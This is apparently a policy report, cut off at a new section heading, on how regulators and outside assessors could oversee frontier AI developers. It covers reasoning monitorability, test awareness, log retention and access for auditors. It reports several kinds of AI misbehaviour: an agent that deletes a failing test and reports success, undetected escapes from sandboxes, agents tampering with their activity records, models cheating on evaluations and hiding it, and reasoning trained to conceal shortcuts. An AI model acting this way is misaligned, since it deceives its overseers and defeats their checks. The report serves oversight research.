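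The share of AI-written changes that a person reviews shows whether anyone is supervising the work, but a high share can mean that the reviews are rushed. If Alder's agents make 4,800 changes a day and ten employees spend eight hours each checking all of them, the review rate is 100% and each change gets one minute. If the same people checked a tenth of the changes, they could spend ten minutes on each. ARI therefore pairs the rate with a test of meaningful oversight, which covers whether people can step in before a change takes effect, whether the volume and speed of the work leave them time to assess it, and whether they have enough information to do so. An auditor can check the first from timestamps. The other two require judgement and probably interviews with the reviewers.

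All these figures are more useful for tracking one company over time than for ranking several, at least until a regulator standardizes the definitions. A sudden jump in any figure would give officials a reason to ask questions, even if nobody knew exactly what the figure meant.

### Perplexity as a public measure

In late 2026, three companies voluntarily published a different kind of internal figure. On 22 November, Pachocki released the perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it was not trained on. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and if it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2.

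OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, or loss, which it measured on its own internal code after pre-training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the graph also includes a model stronger than any OpenAI has released. Outsiders therefore learned roughly how far OpenAI's internal work was ahead of its products, which they would not have learned through SB 53.

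On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on superintelligence based partly on perplexity, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they suggest that developers agree on limits, using perplexity and other tests, and cross each one only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. For the first limit, a developer would have to show that it could still monitor its models. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have, and that outsiders can't verify the perplexity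 figures.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's loss curve but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. The table shows figures for OpenAI's models from Kaplan's article, as IT之家 reports them. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI, and higher is better.

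| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that companies could manipulate the measure. For example, a developer might leave the kind of text used in the test out of pre-training and teach it to the model later. A limit on pre-training alone could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat for higher scores.

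Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors based inside the companies. He also suggests a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model internally to develop its successor. Outsiders would then have time to examine the model, if the company told them it existed.

These objections are strong against a limit based on perplexity alone, but OpenAI did not propose one. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units. The comparison problem looks solvable. With OpenAI's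 permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data and reported a loss of 0.819, which is directly comparable with OpenAI's results because both companies split text into tokens in the same way. An outside assessor with the data and the models could also check the figures.

Perplexity is worth disclosing alongside other information. It would be a poor warning sign on its own, because OpenAI's curve hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though its models improved enormously.

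### Would such reports give away trade secrets?

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that companies normally guard pre-training figures closely. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Calvin argues that the figures can't be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI released them. That goes too far, since a company may accept commercial harm for a cause it supports, or publish because its figures look good. Still, Microsoft and Anthropic soon followed. Anthropic did so within weeks of its stock-market listing, though Mowshowitz had expected securities law to keep it silent until mid-December.

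How much a disclosure helps rivals depends on what it contains. Rivals can learn from a loss curve how good a model is, but not how to build one. A breakdown of research computing is more revealing, because it could show which methods a company is prioritizing. Transcripts of AI agents at work might contain the methods themselves. ARI's plan roughly follows this order. The public gets summaries of the safety section, the government gets the measures in confidence, and the company keeps the detailed records unless an examiner needs them.

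The industry groups' worry about theft is harder to answer, because an office that held reports on every leading developer's automated research would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and a state disaster agency may not be the best place to protect them. Collecting percentages but not methods would limit the damage from a leak. ARI would also require security to match the sensitivity of the reports, and exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. The risk of theft is a good reason for the government to collect little information and guard it well, but a weak reason to collect none.

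## Can monitoring bodies still understand what the systems are doing?

An assessor who has every record of an unreleased model still has to work out what the model did and why. Assessors can usually do this with today's systems, but it became harder during 2026. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, calls the relevant property monitorability. It defines this as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

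### What each kind of evidence can show

Suppose Alder, the invented developer, asks an agent running on its model Birch to repair a program until it passes every test. The agent can't fix the last fault, so it deletes the test that reveals the fault and reports success.

Alder's log of actions (the commands the agent ran and the files it changed) would show that the agent deleted the test, but not whether it considered the test obsolete or wanted to hide a failure. Such logs are most useful when an action is incriminating by itself, such as copying a model's weights to an outside server. They help much less when every step looks like ordinary engineering, and not at all if the action was never logged or somebody later removed the entry.

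Birch's written reasoning might reveal its motive, for example by saying that nobody would notice the missing test. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces the next token, so it has had to work through long problems in text, much as a person uses paper for long division. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) made this argument and called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that reading the text will miss harms that need no complex reasoning. Deleting a file takes little thought, so Birch might never mention it in its reasoning.

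The reasoning can also be misleading. In 2025 Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Later research suggests that these figures exaggerate the problem, because a hint can shape the written steps even when the model doesn't mention it. Few outsiders see the full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows its customers only summaries, and some of Anthropic's models omit the reasoning by default.

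When several agents work together, their messages can show which agent suggested what. Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face could trace how the agents cooperated because they had written to one another in text. Future systems might store memories and exchange information as lists of numbers, which would be much harder to read. A model's internal activity already takes that form. It is there even when the model writes nothing, but assessors need special tools to interpret it.

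### How monitoring weakened in 2026

For *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, nonprofits and universities. They concluded in May that the systems' written reasoning was the most informative signal available. They also concluded that current oversight depended on conditions that were likely to weaken, and identified more than twenty ways this could happen. In a personal note on the study, Taylor called present oversight "Not great, not terrible".

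AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that the experts disagreed about how bad the loss of readable reasoning would be. They were divided on whether models that reason entirely in their internal state will replace those that reason in text, and on whether developers could prevent enough harm by watching models' actions and blocking suspicious ones. If developers could, unreadable reasoning would matter less for preventing harm, but investigators would still struggle to explain any harm that occurred.

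*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published by AISI in December, measured many of the properties that monitoring depends on and found them weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed problems that would take six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

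AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, about one run in six there ended in an undetected escape. Because AISI ordered the escapes and tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, the result is better evidence of what the model can do than of what it is inclined to do. A newer model, whose developer is not publicly known and which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, scored 32%.

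AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against behavior that is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. But AISI sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

### Why reasoning becomes harder to read

Better models may be harder to monitor even if their developers do nothing improper. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined how well models reason without writing out their steps and how well they can control what they write. Models with lower perplexity after pre-training reasoned better without writing. Some changes to the design of a model's network had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning.

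Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. The study still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. The perplexity figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 therefore have a second use. If they fell sharply, a monitoring body would have reason to check whether it can still rely on written reasoning.

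Training can also damage the evidence directly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a Google post from October, describes a small training run, separate from Google's products, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. The post presents this as an accident. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the full safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

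A monitoring body that counted only admissions would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. The run was small, so the exact percentages may not apply to a frontier model, but the comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in admissions. Google says it avoids training its models against its monitors, and Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes it urging other developers to keep reasoning transparent.

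Some of this damage may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's answer. It improved monitorability in all three test models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. Nobody has shown that it works on a frontier model that no longer needs to write its reasoning down.

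Developers can also make a model somewhat easier to monitor by spending more on computing power. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that a smaller model that reasons at greater length can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. A company serving millions of customers would pay for that extra computing power on every request.

### When a model recognises a test

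A safety test is useful because it shows how a model behaves in general. If the model acts differently when it suspects a test, the results show only how it behaves under observation. According to 凤凰网科技, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

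Suppose an AI system behaves well in all 1,000 runs of a safety test. If the runs are a fair sample of real use, an assessor can be 95% confident that the system misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time. But if the system suspected it was being tested in 960 of the runs, and those runs provide no evidence of how it behaves when unobserved, only 40 runs are informative. The assessor can then be 95% confident only that the misbehavior rate is below about 7%.

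In the worst case, a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, but it can also suspect a test and behave as it normally would. An assessor can't tell which from the good behaviour alone. She might compare the test with real use, but models voice such suspicions much less often there. Exame reports that in an OpenAI study, six models suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions examined. Tests built from real work should narrow the gap.

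These counts include only suspicions that the models wrote down. A model that can reason without writing could recognise a test without leaving a sign, so a falling rate might mean better tests or less readable reasoning. A monitoring body should therefore ask for the rate of test awareness alongside every safety score, and check the score against logs from ordinary use. OpenAI's Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests and expects current auditing methods to degrade further, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

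### Using AI to read the evidence

A thousand transcripts of a million words each would take one person more than thirty years of full-time reading. Monitoring bodies therefore have AI do most of the reading, as the Hugging Face investigators did. AISI used an AI monitor and manual review to look for cheating by five models in 475 test runs each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). All five cheated, and when asked about it they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. AISI checked the monitor against examples people had identified by hand, and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

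An assessor can check the monitor's alarms by reading the transcripts it flagged, but finding out what it missed is much harder. If one in a thousand of the unflagged transcripts contains misconduct, an assessor who reads 300 of them at random has about a one in four chance of seeing a case. Planting known examples of misconduct among the transcripts gives a better estimate of the miss rate, but only for the kinds of misconduct the assessor thought to plant.

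Giving an AI monitor more evidence can make it miss more violations. Exame describes a simulated security test in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed the actions of GPT-6 Astra and missed 19% of the violations. When it also received GPT-6 Astra's full written reasoning, it missed 51%. OpenAI didn't explain the decline or say how many records the comparison included, so this may be an unusual case. The monitor may have missed more because the reasoning contained plausible excuses for actions that would otherwise have looked suspicious. In other tests, the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions didn't reveal.

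Models from the same family may also share blind spots, so a monitoring body would want a different developer's model to read the reasoning. OpenAI has sometimes prevented this. It temporarily asked AISI to process its models' full reasoning only with OpenAI models, which AISI said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) records a similar request for transcripts from GPT-5. Companies have reason to worry that raw reasoning could help competitors train their models. That worry is a reason to run the other developer's model in a secure environment, but it doesn't justify letting the company under examination supply the only model that reads the reasoning.

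### Looking inside the model

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. The simplest tool is a probe, a small detector that researchers train to recognise a pattern of internal activity, such as one associated with a request for dangerous information. Developers already use probes in some products, and Google lists them among Gemini 4 Argon's safeguards. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues consider more advanced methods promising but too immature to make up for losses elsewhere.

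Researchers already use the more advanced methods experimentally in audits. According to Taylor, examining a model's internal activity is one way to find hidden goals that researchers have deliberately given it, and the search usually succeeds if the model is aware of those goals. Problems the model isn't aware of are usually much harder to catch. Taylor also wants researchers to measure whether a model's internal concepts change during reinforcement learning, because such changes might make it harder to build effective tools afterwards.

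For now, a monitoring body could use such tools to decide which transcripts to read first, or to check a suspicion raised by other evidence. It shouldn't clear a model on their results alone, because a probe detects only the patterns researchers trained it to recognise, and one that worked on one version of a model may need retesting on the next.

### Which records and reports would help

Investigators can't examine evidence that a company has deleted. California requires developers to keep unredacted copies of their public safety documents for five years, but that requirement doesn't cover their agents' logs. *Loss of Oversight* recommends keeping enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. In practice, that means keeping the agents' actions, reasoning and messages, the monitors' alerts, and the exact version of the model. Companies needn't store the model's internal activity,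 because researchers can recalculate it later from the model and a complete transcript.

Storing the logs would be cheap. If Alder's agents produced 100 billion tokens a day, at four bytes each, a year's output would fill about 146 terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping it would cost about $35,000 a year, and several times that with backups and a searchable index. The bigger problem is the risk of a leak, because the logs would contain customers' data and trade secrets. A law could reduce this risk by requiring the company to keep logs of tests and internal use for a long time, keep customers' conversations for a shorter period, and stop deleting logs immediately once it discovers an incident.

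The logs also need protection from the agents they describe. OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. According to 凤凰网科技, the agents' reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning. A developer could send logs to a separate system where agents and engineers can add entries but not change them. The developer could also give an outside body a daily hash of the records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited them.

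The hashes would cost almost nothing, but the company would need engineers' time to build the separate system and staff outside the research teams to run it. A permanent record could also conflict with customers' rights to have their data deleted, in which case the company could erase the data and keep the entry's hash with a note of the reason. Hashes prove only that nobody changed what the company recorded. To find out whether it recorded everything, an auditor would have to compare the logs with other evidence, such as the data centre's list of computing jobs.

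Developers should also have to disclose changes that make reasoning less readable. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all voluntarily reported such problems. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recounts that OpenAI acknowledged "a substantial decrease" in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability but released the model anyway, and suggests that concern for reputation may not be enough to preserve readability. A legal duty could cover new architectures that allow more unwritten reasoning, any training that rewards or penalises the written reasoning, and large changes in test results, such as the increase from six minutes to 40.

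Disclosing why a model's reasoning has become harder to read could reveal valuable designs. Journalists have reported that GPT-6 Astra uses an architecture that lets it do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. A developer could tell the public that readability had fallen and by how much, and share the technical cause only with a regulator or assessor. Restoring readability might cost the developer much more than disclosure, because it might have to run slower or less efficient models.

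Regular reports on how well monitoring works would need consistent measures. Davies and Bearman propose five:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture
- how easily people can read the reasoning
- how faithfully it reflects what the model actually computed
- how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses
- how much better the monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone

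They found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reported all five, but that at least one of the companies had reported each of the five. The list should also include coverage, the share of agents' activity that the monitor reads. OpenAI has said that its reasoning monitor, had it been running, would probably have caught the attack on Hugging Face.

Davies and Bearman expect the extra cost to be relatively low because developers already publish system cards. That seems right for writing the reports, but the measurements behind them require computing power and specialists to design test cases. The measurements also need to be repeated for each new model, since an ability can go unnoticed until someone measures it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually strong control over its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the relevant test didn't exist yet.

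Outside assessors should choose at least some of the test cases, or a company could get a high detection rate by planting easy ones. The cases the monitor missed should stay confidential, because they would show attackers what it can't detect. AISI told the British prime minister on 30 November that it would publish draft standards within weeks, Инк reports. The voluntary standards will cover monitoring, the transparency of automated research and risk management.

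## What access do outside assessors need?

The access an assessor needs depends on her question. Anyone can learn a good deal about whether a chatbot treats men and women differently by asking it questions. Finding out whether a model is hiding an ability may require looking inside it. Companies resist giving deeper access because it can expose trade secrets and weaken security, so companies and assessors both need to know what each kind of access adds.

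### From the public product to the staff

Suppose Alder claims that its model Birch could not help a novice make a biological weapon, and an assessor wants to check.

If the assessor has only the public version of Birch and it refuses to help her, she can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Limits on customer requests may also keep her from running enough tests, and she can't start testing until Birch is on sale.

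Black-box access lets the assessor send queries to Birch, Alder's unreleased model, and read its outputs. As defined in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), this access can include things that customers don't get: Birch's full written reasoning, the option to switch off its filters, and a "helpful-only" version that Alder has not trained to refuse. With these she can find out whether Birch can answer her questions, although the result still depends on her skill at drawing out the answers.

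A model gives every possible next token a probability before it picks one, and these probabilities show how close Birch came to giving a different answer. If Birch named the wrong ingredient but gave the right one a 30% probability, a user who kept asking would soon get it.

Birch's internal activity can reveal something it doesn't write down, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic found unwritten signs of this suspicion in its Mythos Preview model at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written ones. With the right tools, an assessor can also change the internal activity to test whether the suspicion affects behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to suspecting a test, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Assessors can also test this by editing the written reasoning.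 When Apollo Research and OpenAI removed the passages in which OpenAI's o3 speculated about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%.

An assessor who has Birch's weights, or a tool for retraining it on the company's servers, can test what the model could do if someone modified it. A little extra training can bring out an ability that safety training has suppressed but not removed. Such tests matter most when customers can fine-tune the model or a thief might copy it. She can also compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input or the weights would alter the output, and use them to search for dangerous prompts instead of guessing.

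Training data helps her judge what Birch could have learned, for instance by showing how much material on pathogens got past Alder's filters. Checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, show when a behaviour appeared and whether later training removed it or only its visible signs. In the Google training run that penalised talk of shortcuts, examining only the final model would have been misleading. *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers have little commercial reason to look for scheming that is hard to see in the finished product.

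Assessors can use documents to check whether Alder's own tests support its claim. At a minimum, a company can give a yes-or-no statement, as OpenAI once did when it attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Full test reports and transcripts also let an assessor check the methods, and may show that Alder reported only results obtained with the safeguards on. Staff can then explain why Alder dropped a test, or say whether anyone follows the written procedure.

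More intrusive access isn't always more useful. To check Alder's claim that a monitor reads every agent's actions, an assessor needs the logs and a conversation with the research team that switched the monitor off. Access to Birch's weights would be more intrusive but wouldn't help her check the claim.

### The case against relying on queries

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that assessors needed to see inside models. Assessors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and black-box methods had proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour). Casper also co-wrote the paper by Charnock and colleagues, which builds on this argument.

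In a 2025 "auditing game", researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. The teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the one team that could only send queries failed. This shows that deeper access can help, but not whether the weights, the data or both made the difference, because the successful teams had both. The sample was also small, with only one team lacking that access. Goyal and colleagues cite a later comparison in which lie detectors that used a model's internal activity only weakly outperformed those that didn't.

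### How many runs does it take to find a rare behaviour?

Some behaviours are hard to find by querying simply because they are rare. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Setting this equal to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, an assessor needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An assessor who stopped after 10,000 runs would have a 37% chance of missing it. Yet a product that handled ten million similar tasks a day would produce it about 1,000 times daily.

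The cost depends on what counts as a run. At one cent for a short question and answer, 30,000 runs cost $300. If each run is an agent's task that takes an hour and costs $5, the total is $150,000, and an assessor with one week of access would have to run about 180 copies of the model continuously. She would also need a monitor to read the results, and if it detects only half the cases, she would need 60,000 runs.

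Measuring how often the behaviour occurs takes far more runs than seeing it once. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, an assessor would need to see the behaviour roughly 100 times, which takes about a million runs if it occurs once in 10,000. An assessor with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between testing a few situations thoroughly and testing many superficially.

The formula also assumes that her runs resemble real use. If Birch misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, a million runs without that phrase won't reveal the problem.

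Deeper access can sometimes replace repeated runs. Suppose a dangerous reply would begin with a particular token, and the model Birch gives that token a probability of one in 10,000. An assessor who can see token probabilities learns this from one query. This works only if she knows which tokens to look for. If a model reasons before it answers, the probabilities also depend on that reasoning, so she would still have to average over many runs.

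### Trading access for data

Goyal and colleagues measured such trade-offs in November 2026. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor, and varied three resources together: how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could make, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. For each of three tasks, they trained and tested the probe 64 times at each combination, then looked for different combinations that gave equally good audits.

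The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that answer yes or no, with gaps of different sizes. Increasing the queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large (the biggest possible gap is 1). A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs.

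In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. The probe had to spot these answers from 1,500 other small classifiers. Its score was how often it would rank a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With access to only the yes-or-no prediction, the probe scored 0.5 no matter how much data or computing power it had. On average, access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model.

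The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked the model whether a statement was true, and the model had a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table gives the largest probe's average score across the four models, on the same scale as before.

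| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 300 | 560 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text only** | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.806 | 0.850 | 0.863 |
| **Text and word probabilities** | 0.727 | 0.810 | 0.847 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| **The same plus one layer of internal activity** | 0.924 | 0.953 | 0.965 | 0.978 | 0.981 |

The researchers call the trade-off between resources an exchange rate. An auditor with 1,800 transcripts and no word probabilities scored 0.850, and one with 560 transcripts and word probabilities scored 0.847. At that level of accuracy, an auditor without word probabilities therefore needed about three times as many transcripts. The rate was lower at a score of about 0.81, where 560 transcripts without word probabilities matched 300 with them, a ratio of less than two to one.

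On average, no amount of data in the study made up for lacking the first layer of internal activity. Results were better with that layer and 100 transcripts than with 3,000 transcripts and no such layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Mistral was an exception, because more data could make up for the missing layers. A company that refuses to reveal word probabilities could reasonably offer an auditor more transcripts instead, but transcripts would be a poor substitute for internal activity.

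The high scores held only for the kind of lie the probe was trained on. With full access and the most data, its average score fell from 0.99 on that kind to 0.67 on new kinds. It did no better than guessing (0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral) when the models picked a wrong answer to a hazardous question from a user who stated a harmful purpose. More transcripts usually made the internal-activity probes slightly worse on new kinds of lies, and deeper access did too for some kinds. The probe may have learned to recognise a model that has been told to lie, which wouldn't help an auditor catch one that lies without being told to.

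These exchange rates are too specific to write into a law. Two of the tasks used tiny classifiers and artificial data, and the third used benchmark lies whose labels the researchers already knew. A real auditor of an unreleased model wouldn't have thousands of confirmed lies to learn from. The study also covered only internal activity, so it doesn't show how useful access to weights, training data or interviews would be. Other methods might get more from the same resources, so the scores are minimums. The more useful general finding is that a rule specifying an auditor's access should also specify the question she must answer and the data and computing power she gets.

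### What assessors have asked for

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for testing dangerous capabilities. The EU's Code of Practice provides for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues intend the levels to correspond to the Code's standards of best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
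|---|---|---|---|
| **AL1** | Black-box queries | Minimal, such as the system prompt, a list of safeguards and brief statements about internal tests | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| **AL2** | Also word probabilities, some internal activity and fine-tuning | Substantial, such as test methods and figures on how well the safeguards work | A significant jump in capabilities |
| **AL3** | Also gradients and the ability to change internal activity | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and details of the training data | A step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the result |

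Access also depends on how much time assessors have. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, assessors can run existing tests but can seldom design new ones or repeat those that failed, so access to gradients would be of little use to them. During a longer period, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one assessed.

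METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides the assessment into three parts. The alignment assessment analyses incidents that have already happened at the developer and examines whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. The other two parts cover whether internal agents could get away with serious harm and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research.

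Even AL3 might not be enough for the alignment assessment. An assessor could have every gradient of the finished model and still not know that its predecessor had escaped from a sandbox in March, or that the company had then trained the model until such escapes stopped appearing in tests. To find out, she would need incident records, checkpoints from before and after the training, and interviews with the people who decided on it. METR asked for similar access in its July plan for investigating individual incidents. Charnock and colleagues include training data and known incidents in their list of information types, but not interviews. Brundage and colleagues include staff interviews, governance records and information on how a company allocates its computing power.

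Some companies have begun to offer this kind of access. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's November 2026 promise to give four outside organisations checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with researchers, as each assessment requires. Anthropic has said its embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

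Apollo Research suggests that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what a company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. The company's own use has already shown that such access is practical and useful. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for the leading developers, would benefit from this rule. But a company that never examines its models' internal activity would not have to let outsiders examine it, so the rule would need a minimum level of access. Apollo Research proposes one that includes raw reasoning, fine-tuning, internal activity and versions of the model with fewer safeguards.

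### Protecting secrets

Companies have some grounds for objecting to deeper access. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and an honest one who works for several developers could unintentionally pass one company's methods to another. Hackers also target assessors. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to query public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

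Most of this risk comes from letting secrets leave the developer's control, which an assessor rarely needs. She can examine the model's internal activity or retrain a copy through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. She can read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room on site. Charnock and colleagues list further precautions that other industries use routinely, including background checks, accounts that expire automatically, access limited by role, and logs of every file opened. Brundage and colleagues would let only part of an audit team see certain material. They also suggest having an AI system summarise information too sensitive to share, though the auditors would then depend on the AI not to leave out anything important.

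Supervised queries are a good compromise for training data. An assessor could ask how many documents describe a certain laboratory technique and get back only a number. She could also submit a program that searches the data for her test questions and reports only what share of them it found. The company could block queries narrow enough to reveal individual documents.

If the company supervises the assessor's work, it can see what she is looking for. It could then train the next model on her questions, or answer them with a different model from the one it plans to release. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read, could protect both sides. The company would load the model, the assessor would load her tests, and only the agreed results would come out. A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing the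 data behind it, could confirm that the answers came from the right model.

Neither technique is ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues say that both must become more efficient for large computations, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once. Until they are ready, an assessor could hold back some questions until the last day and ask for a hash of the tested weights, so that a regulator can later compare it with the released model.

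Providing access also takes staff time, and the people who can set up secure access to a model's internal activity may also be preparing its release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the assessors and using standard terms so that the two sides don't have to negotiate each evaluation from scratch. A developer could reuse most of the set-up for its next model, so the first assessment would probably take the most staff time.

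## Can an assessor working inside a company be independent?

In an embedded evaluation, outside assessors work in a developer's offices or systems for weeks or months. They can read records and question staff in ways they could not from outside the company, but the developer controls the building, the computers and usually the decision to invite them back.

### From visiting testers to embedded evaluators

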